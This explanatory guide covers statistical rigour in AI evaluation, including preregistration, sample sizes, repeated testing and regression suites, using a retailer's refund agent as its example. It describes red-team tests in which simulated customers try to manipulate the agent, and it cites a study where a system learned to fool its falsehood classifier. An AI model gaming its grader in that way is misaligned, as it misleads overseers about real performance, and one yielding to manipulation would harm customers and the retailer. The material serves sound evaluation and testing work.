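A result of 2%, or 40 failures, is inside the predicted range and below the threshold, so the retailer releases the agent if it also meets the requirement on valid requests. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5% to 2.7%, so the true rate is probably below 3% too. The team doesn't need to explain why it got 2% rather than 1.5%, because a difference that small can arise by chance, and anyone who looks for another cause will probably find a false one.

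A result of 2.8% would pass by a thinner margin, but its interval would extend to about 3.6%. A stricter retailer could register a rule that the whole interval must lie below 3%, which would let the agent fail at most 45 cases, or 2.25%. The choice between the two rules affects how many test cases the retailer needs, and the retailer should make it before the test.

At 4%, or 80 failures, the prediction has failed and the retailer cannot release the agent. The interval is about 3.2% to 5.0%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Most of the failures involve fake policy extracts, and somebody will probably argue that real customers rarely go to such trouble. The registered action still applies, because the team could have made that argument when it chose the tactics. The argument may be true, and it could be a good reason to weight the tactics differently next time. Once the engineers have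 repaired the agent, they need a new registration and at least some new cases.

A result of 0.2%, or four failures, would be well below the predicted range. Even if the true rate were 0.8%, the bottom of that range, a test of this size would produce four or fewer failures only about once in 2,500 runs. Either the new model is far better than the team thought or something is wrong with the test. The simulated customers may have given up after one refusal, or the grader may have missed promises worded in an unfamiliar way. The agent may also have started refusing everybody, which the 500 valid requests would reveal.

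The team can separate these explanations fairly quickly by giving the grader old conversations that contain known violations and reading a sample of the new ones. The most useful check is the comparison with the baseline, Configuration 14. If it also drops from 1.8% to about 0.2% on the new cases, the new model is not the cause. If none of the checks finds a problem, the retailer releases the agent and records that its prediction was too pessimistic.

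A study that Carro and colleagues use as an example shows how a good score can come from a bad measure. In 2023, Casper and colleagues trained a system to write prompts that would make GPT-3 produce false statements. The reconstructed target was a falsehood rate above 70%, up from a normal rate of about 30%. In one version, the system learned from a classifier trained on ChatGPT's judgments of what was false, and the measured rate reached 76%, which would count as success if only the target were checked. But the GPT-3 outputs showed no apparent tendency to be false. They were mostly toxic text or code-like nonsense, which suggests that the system had learned to fool the classifier.

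The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has applied the same principle. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes a pilot scheme in which quick automated tests come first and any concerning or surprising finding triggers a more intensive evaluation. The automated tests take a few days, while the most thorough evaluation, with full expert red-teaming, can take several weeks.

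### Proving that the plan came first

An insurer might later ask the retailer to show that it chose 3% before it saw the result. A date typed at the top of the document wouldn't prove that. Even Git, which many programmers use to track changes to files, lets the person who saves a change set its date.

A cryptographic hash solves part of the problem. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a short, 256-bit string. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The retailer sends only the hash to an independent timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. Later, the retailer gives the plan to the insurer, who computes its hash. If this matches the signed hash, the plan existed in exactly this form no later than the signed time.

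The authority never sees the plan, and nobody can recover the text from the hash unless the file is short enough to guess. If the file contained only a failure rate to one decimal place, an outsider could hash all 1,001 possibilities from 0.0% to 100.0% and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this.

PRML, a proposal whose developer sought funding in 2026 on the donation platform Manifund, packages these steps for AI evaluations. Before a run, the evaluator fills in a file with nine fields. The software hashes the file, obtains a timestamp, and can add the hash to a public log. Anyone can later check the receipt offline to see whether the result passed, whether it failed, or whether somebody altered the file. The developer claims only that the receipt proves the criterion was set before the run, not that the result is correct.

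A timestamp cannot show that the test came after the plan. The retailer could run the test on Monday, choose a threshold that the agent had passed, and get a genuine timestamp on Tuesday. It could also register five plans with five thresholds and later reveal only the most flattering one. Or it could run the test several times and discard the bad results. If the agent's true failure rate were 3.5%, it would pass the 3% threshold in about 12% of tests. Over five tests on fresh cases, it would have a nearly 50% chance of passing at least once.

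PRML does not yet close this gap. Its developer says that the software has no standard way to link a registered plan to evidence from the run that followed, and has set aside $13,000 of a $30,000 budget for building one. Other researchers have found partial solutions:

- The evaluator can register before the system exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* treats only the first eligible model released after registration, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test, and the five later models as exploratory. No one could have discarded an earlier run on a model that did not exist.
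- Under the protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, every confirmatory audit that an evaluator starts uses up part of a fixed error budget, including any that the evaluator abandons. A team that accepts a 5% overall risk of a false pass might allow itself five attempts at 1% each. Each attempt then needs stronger evidence than a single test would.
- A full log makes discarded work visible. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of how evaluation choices change model rankings, reports 147 amendments to its plan, keeps its negative results, and discloses four defective launches that the researchers halted. This openness is valuable, though few readers will check 147 amendments.
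- Outside review before the test can also help. Carro and colleagues point out that a reviewer who requires even minor changes to the plan makes life difficult for anyone who has secretly finished the study already.

The last two methods depend partly on people. Readers of a log have to trust that it includes every run, and a reviewer has to be willing to ask for changes.

Evaluators often skip the more basic step of publishing their criterion. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government-backed testing scheme, asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. PRML's developer read all 29 published case studies and, according to the Manifund page, could work out the decision rule in only three, and only one gave an explicit numerical threshold. The developer has an interest in finding such a gap, but published the assessment of each document for others to check.

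Demand for the software is still uncertain. One assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That may well be enough for a client who trusts the assessor, and the hash adds most when the reader trusts neither the company nor its tester. The developer will put the project into maintenance mode if no organisation requires or adopts PRML and no paid project closes by 1 February 2027. The deadline was originally 1 December 2026 and the criterion was narrower, and the developer published a correction when both changed.

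### Public, embargoed and private plans

Anyone can read a publicly registered plan from the start, so outsiders can suggest improvements and notice if the results never appear. The drawback for the retailer is that dishonest customers could learn which ten tactics it tests and use a different one. If the plan included the test conversations, those could also end up in the vendor's training data, and the next model might pass because it had been trained on them.

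An embargoed registration goes into a public repository with a timestamp but stays closed for a time, which protects the test items until the team has used them. A fixed opening date is better than letting the team decide when to open the registration, because a team that can keep it closed indefinitely can hide tests that went badly.

A private registration goes only to selected people, such as an auditor, a review board or an insurer, so the public has to trust whoever holds it. Carro and colleagues allow for private registration, and advise evaluators to remove sensitive or irrelevant details before submitting a plan.

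The retailer could publish the claim, the prediction, the threshold and the actions, along with a hash of the test cases, and give the cases only to its auditor. After the test, it could release a few retired conversations as examples. Keeping test items secret is already normal in other settings. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a US government programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

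The AI Security Institute's preregistration is mostly an internal tool. Staff approve the plan before they start work on the model, as the International Network recommends. The plan covers the background and risk models, the methods, the procedure for drawing out the model's capabilities, and the overall form of the results, including the headline statements that staff expect to make. The institute says this reduces work during the short period before a release and leaves time for quality checks, but it does not list preventing reinterpretation as an aim.

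The institute leaves the final prompts, settings and tool setup out of the plan because staff have to tune them once they have access to the model. This is reasonable when the goal is to find the most a model can do, but it again allows a researcher to try fifteen prompts and keep the convenient one. The institute reduces this risk by tuning on one set of tasks and testing on another. The retailer needs less of this freedom because it can specify the exact prompt that its customers' conversations will use.

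Published plans of any kind seem rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published information about 635 AI benchmarks. PRML's developer reports that the system's preregistration field was empty for all of them. This overstates the absence of planning, because the system would miss plans that evaluators kept private.

### What European law requires

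Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. Paragraph 8, as worded in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires them to test the system before putting it on the market or into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose.

A rule such as "no release above 3%" would fit this wording, but the provider chooses the number. The paragraph does not require a prediction, an independent timestamp or publication, so a provider could comply with an internal document and a threshold that almost any system would meet. The retailer's registration goes much further, though its agent probably would not count as high-risk anyway, because that category covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices.

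The obligation does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The same dates apply to the robustness requirement in Article 15. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance.

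Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt from the requirements unless their design later changes significantly. A significant design change will therefore legally require their providers to retest. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change.

### Stating the assumptions

People can still draw too broad a conclusion from a well-registered number. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should publish and justify the assumptions that connect their test results to a claim of safety, and that independent experts should review the justifications. The paper is about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, but the three assumptions it identifies in tests of existing models have close equivalents for the retailer.

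Evaluators assume that they have considered every relevant way to cause harm. For the refund agent, they assume that the ten tactics cover what dishonest customers will try, which the retailer could check against a year of real disputes. They also assume that the test task represents the real one well, so that if simulated customers cannot manipulate the agent, real customers cannot either. To check this, staff who handle difficult customers every day could spend an afternoon trying to manipulate it. Finally, evaluators assume that they pushed hard enough, since a model may have abilities that a weak test fails to bring out. The retailer could check whether failures keep rising when customers make ten demands instead of five.

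Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators who cannot justify these assumptions should draw no conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. The retailer could then report only that the agent failed in 2% of these 2,000 conversations, not that it resists manipulation.

For predictions about future models, they add further assumptions, including that evaluators can forecast accurately. They note that a good track record could justify some confidence in evaluators' forecasts, but that evaluators did not have one in 2024. Registered forecasts, such as one by OpenAI, are one way to build such a record.

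In the most contentious part of their proposal, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators could stop the development of high-risk systems if the assumptions do not hold with very high probability. They also think that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for AI systems that act autonomously. Together, these positions would immediately halt a good deal of advanced AI development, which many developers and governments would reject. But stating assumptions is useful even without that penalty. When the retailer opens its second-hand marketplace in November, sellers and buyers may work together to get refunds, a tactic outside the original ten. If the March registration lists the assumption that the ten tactics were enough, the team can see at once which part of its case no longer holds.

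## How many test cases are needed when tests are repeated

The retailer registered 2,000 conversations for its March test but gave no reason for the number. How many it needs depends mainly on how small a change it wants to detect. It needs more if it tests every month, if many of the conversations are similar, or if engineers have already tuned the agent on them.

### Detecting a fall from 90% to 88%

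Suppose the agent's true pass rate is 90% and an update lowers it to 88%. The retailer can only estimate these rates from a sample of conversations, and the estimate varies from sample to sample because of sampling error. The typical size of this error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for a pass rate p on n independent cases. For a score of 88% on 500 cases, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 85% to 91%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of tests. The score is therefore compatible with a true rate of 88% or 90%.

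To choose a sample size, the retailer has to set an error rate and a level of power. With a one-sided error rate of 5%, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time if the agent's performance has not declined. The test is one-sided because it checks only for a decline. Power is the probability of detecting a real decline of a given size, and 80% is a common choice.

Both risks correspond to a number of standard errors. To keep false alarms at 5%, the retailer raises the alarm only if the observed fall exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For a true fall of δ to cross that line 80% of the time, δ has to lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond it. If V/n is the square of the standard error of the difference, then δ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(V/n), which gives

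n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V / δ² = 6.18 × V / δ²

If the retailer tests each version on a separate sample, the variances of the two scores add up:

V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) = 0.0900 + 0.1056 = 0.1956

n = 6.18 × 0.1956 / 0.02² ≈ 3,020 cases per version

It is cheaper to run both versions on the same cases. A difficult conversation is usually difficult for both, so much of the luck in choosing cases cancels out, and only the cases on which the versions disagree say anything about the change. If they disagree on a share d of the cases, then

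V = d − δ² = 0.10 − 0.0004 = 0.0996

n = 6.18 × 0.0996 / 0.02² ≈ 1,540 shared cases

Here, 6% of all cases pass on the old version but fail on the new one, and 4% fail on the old version but pass on the new one. The retailer can estimate d from an earlier retest. If the two versions failed on unrelated cases, they would disagree on 19.6% of all cases, and sharing cases between them would save nothing.

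| True fall | Separate samples, cases per version | Shared cases, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 540 | 240 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,020 | 1,540 |
| 90% to 89% | 11,600 | 6,200 |

To detect a fall half as large, the retailer would need roughly four times as many cases. With 500 separate cases per version, as in its January test, it would detect the fall to 88% only about a quarter of the time.

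*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that allows for several runs of each case. Extra runs reduce the error from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from the choice of cases. In one example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, but unlimited runs would only reduce it to about 6.6. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the average score noisier.

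Testers can check their calculations by testing an unchanged system twice. Kaplan (2026) did this for 40 model configurations in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, using questions about whether a model would seek more resources or power than its task needed. The two scores for the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. If ten intervals had excluded zero, the intervals would have been too narrow.

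### When a test finds no significant difference

Suppose the old version scores 90% on 500 cases and the new one scores 88% on another 500. This test is too small to show whether the update did harm, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 1.9. Somebody will probably still report that the update did no harm, because the difference is not statistically significant.

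In Kaplan's study, an open-weight model refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79% afterwards. With only 35 questions, a drop of this size could be due to chance. The smallest change that a test of this size could reliably detect ranged from 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison, so a developer who relied on one could miss a serious loss of safety.

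A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The retailer assumes that the new version is worse by at least a margin Δ, and accepts it only if the data rule this out. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the fall in score has to be below Δ. With a 2-point margin and 1,540 shared cases, the observed fall has to be less than about 0.7 points. An unchanged agent would pass about 80% of the time, and one that was truly 2 points worse would pass 5% of the time. Using fewer cases makes this test harder to pass. With 500 shared cases, the new version would have to score 0.3 points higher than the old one.

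An equivalence test also rules out a rise larger than the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a preregistered margin of 2 points for accuracy and describes the usual method of two one-sided tests at 5% each, which requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −Δ and +Δ. The retailer would welcome an improvement in its agent, so non-inferiority is usually enough for an update. Equivalence matters more when the retailer replaces the grader, because a shift in either direction would spoil the comparison with earlier scores. With the same margin and disagreement rate, an equivalence test needs about 2,140 shared cases to have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when nothing has changed.

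A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports a detectable gap between the two languages for four models. None exceeded 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's 10-point margin.

The margin should reflect what customers can tolerate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on something concrete, such as a service agreement, and setting it before anyone sees the data. Evaluators who set no margin can still report the smallest one their data would support, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures only as "exclusion bounds", statements about which effects the data rule out. With a newer theory in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026), evaluators can report margins that depend on the data and still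 have a valid error guarantee. This helps with honest reporting, but it doesn't show how many extra failures the retailer's customers would accept.

Repeated non-inferiority tests can let small losses accumulate. In the test with 1,540 cases, a version that is truly one point worse than the last has about a one in three chance of passing. If six such versions passed over a few years, the agent would fall from 90% to 84% without failing a test. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software and found that it occurred regularly under simple approval rules that did not control for repeated errors. The retailer should therefore compare each update with a fixed reference version as well as with the latest one. If the vendor has withdrawn the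 old model, the retailer can use saved results on the same cases as the reference.

### Rare failures

The usual standard error is useless when a test finds no failures, because the formula gives zero. The retailer can instead ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean result very unlikely. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

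p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

So the true failure rate could still be about 1% after 300 cases with no failures. A single failure in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. To show that its agent makes an unauthorised payment in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, the retailer needs about 3,000 conversations with no such payment.

Like any average rate, this bound does not cover deliberate attacks.

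### Cases that resemble each other

All these formulas assume independent cases. Test writers often break this assumption by asking a language model to reword a few scripts many times. If the agent misunderstands one script, it will probably fail most of the rewordings too, so ten of them provide much less information than ten unrelated conversations.

Suppose the cases come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average score is then larger than for independent cases by a factor called the design effect:

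design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample = n / design effect

If the retailer's 2,000 conversations are 200 scripts in ten versions each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample is about 364. The effective sample would be about 1,050 if ρ were 0.1, and 200 if ρ were 1. A smaller effective sample could change the decision in March. With 2,000 independent conversations, the 95% interval for an observed failure rate of 2% ran from about 1.5% to 2.7%, below the 3% threshold. With an effective sample of 364, it runs from about 1% to 4%, which includes the threshold.

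Correlation between versions of the same script also raises the rare-failure bound. If 300 conversations without a failure consist of 60 scripts in five versions each, a ρ of 0.5 reduces the effective sample to 100 and raises the bound from 1% to about 3%. The team can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so it has to take the value from an earlier test or count each script only once.

The effect can be large in published benchmarks too. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of about 9. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Kaplan had a language model write six paraphrases of each question about self-interest, but correctly treated the 30 underlying questions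 as the independent units. The retailer should likewise treat its scripts as the independent units, and it would learn more from a new script than from another rewording of an old one.

### Testing every month

If the agent never changes and the retailer runs twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Engineers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If the tests reuse the same cases, their errors tend to coincide, so the chance of at least one false alarm is lower, but usually still well above 5%.

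The simplest correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each monthly test then has an error rate of 5%/12, or about 0.42%, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% for the whole year, whether or not the tests are independent. But the correction reduces power. With 1,540 shared cases, the chance of detecting the fall to 88% drops from 80% to about 44%, and raising it back to 80% takes about 3,000 cases a month.

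Alpha spending lets the team divide the permitted false-alarm rate, which statisticians call alpha, unequally among the tests. If the retailer expects two model updates during the year, it could allot 1% to the test after each update and 0.3% to each of the other ten. It has to fix this schedule in advance. Medical researchers use alpha spending mainly to analyze a single trial repeatedly while its data accumulate. Because successive analyses share much of their data, statisticians can set less strict limits than simple division would give.

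With anytime-valid tests, the team can check the results after every conversation and stop whenever it likes. One version works like a bet that the agent has got worse. The team starts with a score of 1. Whenever only one version of the agent fails a case, the team multiplies the score by 1.2 if it was the new version and by 0.8 if it was the old one. If the agent has not got worse, the new version should account for at most half of these failures, so the score will not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the team checks. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the general form of this rule to language models, raising the alarm when the score reaches 1/α.

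The guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds when the number of cases is chosen beforehand. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it may fail if the tester stops because of the results so far. The anytime-valid alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value.

This freedom requires extra cases when the fall is small. If the agent falls from 90% to 88%, the bet needs about 2,200 shared cases for an 80% chance of an alarm, compared with 1,540 for a single planned test. But if the agent falls to 85%, the alarm comes after fewer than 400 cases on average. Similar reasoning applies to live systems, and *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) also recommends change-point alarms for them.

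When tests follow a fixed monthly schedule, dividing or spending the error rate is easier to explain to an auditor than an anytime-valid test. An anytime-valid test is better if the team knows it will look at results early. The retailer could also keep the 5% limit each month, repeat any failed test on fresh cases, and act only if both tests fail. This would produce a false alarm in about 3% of years, but the chance of catching a 2-point fall in a given month would drop to 64%. The retailer would have to register this rule beforehand.

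### How a test set wears out

Engineers risk overfitting to the test set when they use the test results to choose what to change. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 500 cases. Every prompt has a true pass rate of 88%, and the results of any two differ on 10% of the cases. The top-scoring prompt will still score about 90% on average because it happens to suit those cases, and the extra 2 points will disappear with new customers.

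The problem can get worse if each new version builds on earlier results, because the engineers gradually learn which quirks of the test set raise the score. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), someone who deliberately exploits this feedback can inflate a score by an amount that grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of attempts and n the number of cases. If the developer fixed all the versions beforehand, the error would grow far more slowly, with √(log k / n).

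Researchers have designed several ways to limit what developers learn from each test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout. Developers work freely with a training set but can query a hidden set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If a result on the training set roughly matches the result on the hidden set, the algorithm confirms this. If not, it releases the hidden-set result with random noise added. The noise limits how much any answer depends on a single case, an idea from differential privacy, which protects individuals in a database. For n independent hidden cases, the number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than n².

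*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses public competitions in which entrants submit repeatedly to climb a leaderboard. Its algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so entrants learn nothing from small, lucky gains. With n test cases and k submissions, the error in the best published score is, with high probability, at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √k.

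The Ladder suits a search for the best model but not a regression test. If the retailer's agent fell from 90% to 80%, the Ladder would still show 90%. Its protection also weakens if one entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the required number of cases grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

The method closest to the retailer's needs is ease.ml/ci, which Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) present in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*. Continuous integration is the software practice of testing every change automatically. After each change, the developer learns only whether the new model passed. There are at most 2ᴴ possible sequences of answers after H tests, so the test set can have steered the developer in only a limited number of ways. The system makes the set large enough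 to be reliable for all of them at once:

n = (H × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerated error in the measured accuracy, and δ, which earlier meant the size of the fall, is now the permitted chance that any of the H estimates is off by more than ε. For 32 tests, an error of one percentage point and 99.99% reliability, about 157,000 labelled cases are needed. If developers see no results, 63,000 are enough. The lower figure also applies if the system replaces the test set as soon as a model passes, because developers then see only failures before the set is replaced. After 32 tests, the system asks for a new test set and can give the old one to the developers.

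Comparing two models within one point takes even more cases, about 642,000 with pass/fail feedback. If the models' predictions differ on at most 10% of cases, a method from Renggli and colleagues can reduce this to 67,000. These numbers are much larger than the 1,540 for a single comparison because they cover 32 tests, keep the risk of error much lower, and hold for the worst possible sequence of changes. Widening the tolerance to five points reduces the 157,000 to about 6,300, but the retailer would then miss the falls it cares about.

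Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that correcting for every possible history is too cautious when most changes are improvements and successive versions are similar. Their procedures account for this similarity and pass the error allowance of each approved change on to later tests. In their experiments, the procedures approved substantially more good changes while controlling the risk of approving a bad one.

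### How large the overfitting has been

Overfitting in practice has usually been far smaller than the worst case. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models kept almost the same ranking, and the newer ones, which had more opportunity to overfit, lost less accuracy. This suggests that the new images were harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces much of the ImageNet gap to a bias in how the new images were selected. Correcting for it reduced the gap from 11.7 points to 3.6.

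A study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions avoided this difficulty because the organisers had fresh test data from the same source. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. A likely reason, proposed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models trained for the same task make similar mistakes, so developers have fewer chance differences between models to choose from.

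Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) report the most direct recent measurement in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models and chose the training settings either on the test set or on a separate one. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on two smaller benchmarks, MNIST-1D and MRPC, but hardly changed the ranking of the models. They conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on test sets if they report it openly. That may be reasonable for ranking models tuned the same way, but the retailer has to compare a score with a fixed threshold, so even uniform inflation can produce a false pass. Each search also tried only 30 random settings, whereas engineers learn from one attempt to the next.

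Prompt tuning has produced somewhat larger effects. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. When they scored the best prompt on the same questions used to choose it, the score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference estimate for the tuned system. Some of this gap comes from a difference in how the reference combines prompts rather than from overfitting, but the gap was large enough to reverse some conclusions. For one model, Yi-1.5, the winning prompt appeared to improve mathematics accuracy from 19.6% to 21.4%, but the reference estimate for the tuned system was 19.3%.

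The retailer's position is closer to this than to the image benchmarks. Its test set is small, and its engineers read the failed conversations and learn far more from them than from a single score. Inflation of 1 to 3 points could use up its whole 2-point margin. The retailer should therefore keep its development and release sets apart and tell engineers only whether a version passed or failed on the release set. It can also measure overfitting by running the current version on fresh cases from the same source. With 2,000 old and 2,000 fresh independent cases and a pass rate near 90%, it could reliably detect inflation of about 2.5 points.

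## Retesting after a change to the model, prompt or tools

The retailer's March registration covers only customers who try to manipulate the agent. The vendor's new model could also have broken an ordinary task that worked in January, such as issuing partial refunds, and that nobody thought to register. To find such failures, the retailer needs to run a regression suite after every change.

### How regression testing differs for language models

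Most ordinary software gives the same output for the same input, so programmers can write down the correct output in advance, and one failed test after an update usually means the update introduced a bug. A language model, however, can refuse a refund in hundreds of acceptable wordings, and the same request can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Tests therefore have to check properties of an answer, such as whether it states the right amount, and a single new failure after a change may not have been caused by the change.

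Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) gave an early account of the problem in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*. They asked five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They used four prompts: a short instruction before the comment, the same instruction after it, a detailed description of toxicity, and the short instruction with two labelled examples. The test data were 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

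When each pair of models was treated as a possible update, accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons. The same update often raised accuracy with one prompt and lowered it with another. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on Civil Comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the short instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the prompt containing examples. The detailed description was the best prompt for the four older models, but on the newest it scored 8.7 points below the prompt with examples, so a developer who had chosen it for an older model would have had to choose again after updating.

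Even when an update raised accuracy, it almost always caused at least one regression, where a correct label became wrong. On the GitHub data, 90% of the regressions involved toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. A moderation tool would therefore have got worse mainly at catching abuse. Random variation probably doesn't explain most of the regressions, because 64% of them occurred where a model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs.

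The accuracy figures for Civil Comments can mislead because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, more than any of the models. Ma and colleagues report similar results with F1, a measure that also penalises missed toxic comments. The models are now obsolete, but Xu and Wu found the same pattern when they compared GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with regressions despite a higher average.

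Ma and colleagues argue that individual answers change too often for developers to treat every case as a separate test. An overall average is too coarse, so they recommend testing slices, which are groups of cases with something in common. A test fails only if a slice's score falls by more than a set amount.

### Building the suite and recording a baseline

Two frameworks describe how to apply this to working products. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) draws on experience with an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026) is for companies that build their own AI systems.

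Zhou recommends a small, frozen suite of core tasks and past failures, including successful attacks that testers have turned into repeatable cases. After a model update, Badagi and colleagues would first recheck failures that a prompt edit once fixed, because the new model may interpret the edit differently. They add each new incident to the suite and confirm that the suite catches it before they release the fix. Otherwise, a later pass might only mean that the test doesn't work.

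Suppose the retailer freezes 1,000 cases in ten groups of 100, such as partial refunds, late deliveries and address changes. It marks 60 cases as essential because a failure could send money to the wrong person or reveal private information. Engineers can read this suite because it is meant to help them find what broke. The retailer still needs the hidden release set to support any claim about how well the agent performs.

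The retailer should choose its test cases first and then record the baseline on fresh runs. Suppose it instead keeps only the conversations that the agent passed in one run, and uses that run as the baseline. The baseline would be 100% even if the agent passes each conversation only 90% of the time. An unchanged agent would then score about 90% on the next run, and the team would waste time investigating the drop as a regression.

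Running the old version a second time shows how many results change by chance. In this example, 25 of the cases that passed on the first run fail on the second, and about as many that failed now pass. Essential cases need more runs, because 20 runs have an 88% chance of revealing a failure that occurs 10% of the time.

Before testing the new model, the retailer registers what it expects to change:

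- It predicts 890 to 920 passes, with 25 to 50 old passes becoming failures.
- It accepts the new version only if the data rule out an overall fall of 2 points or more.
- It repairs the agent if any group falls by more than 10 points.
- It blocks release after any failure on an essential case, once a person has read the conversation and confirmed that the grader was right.

The last rule is deliberately strict. Over 1,200 runs of the essential cases, an agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 70% chance of failing at least once. If one failure in 1,000 runs is still too many for payments, the retailer should put a limit in the payment software, where the model cannot override it.

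As in the March registration, the retailer then runs both versions in the same week, with the same grader and simulated customers. Badagi and colleagues also advise changing one thing at a time, so the engineers should test the new model with the old prompts first, then test any new prompts.

### An example with 1,000 cases

Passes rise from 900 to 910, which somebody will probably report as an improvement of one percentage point.

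| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version fails | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The versions disagree on 90 cases. With the formula for shared cases, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.09 − 0.01²) / √1,000 ≈ 0.0095

or 0.95 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 2.9, so the gain is within noise. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 50 would occur about a third of the time.

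The update still passes the registered test for the overall score, because the one-sided 95% upper bound on the fall in score is about 0.6 points, well below the 2-point margin. Both predictions were also right, so a team that looked only at totals would release the agent.

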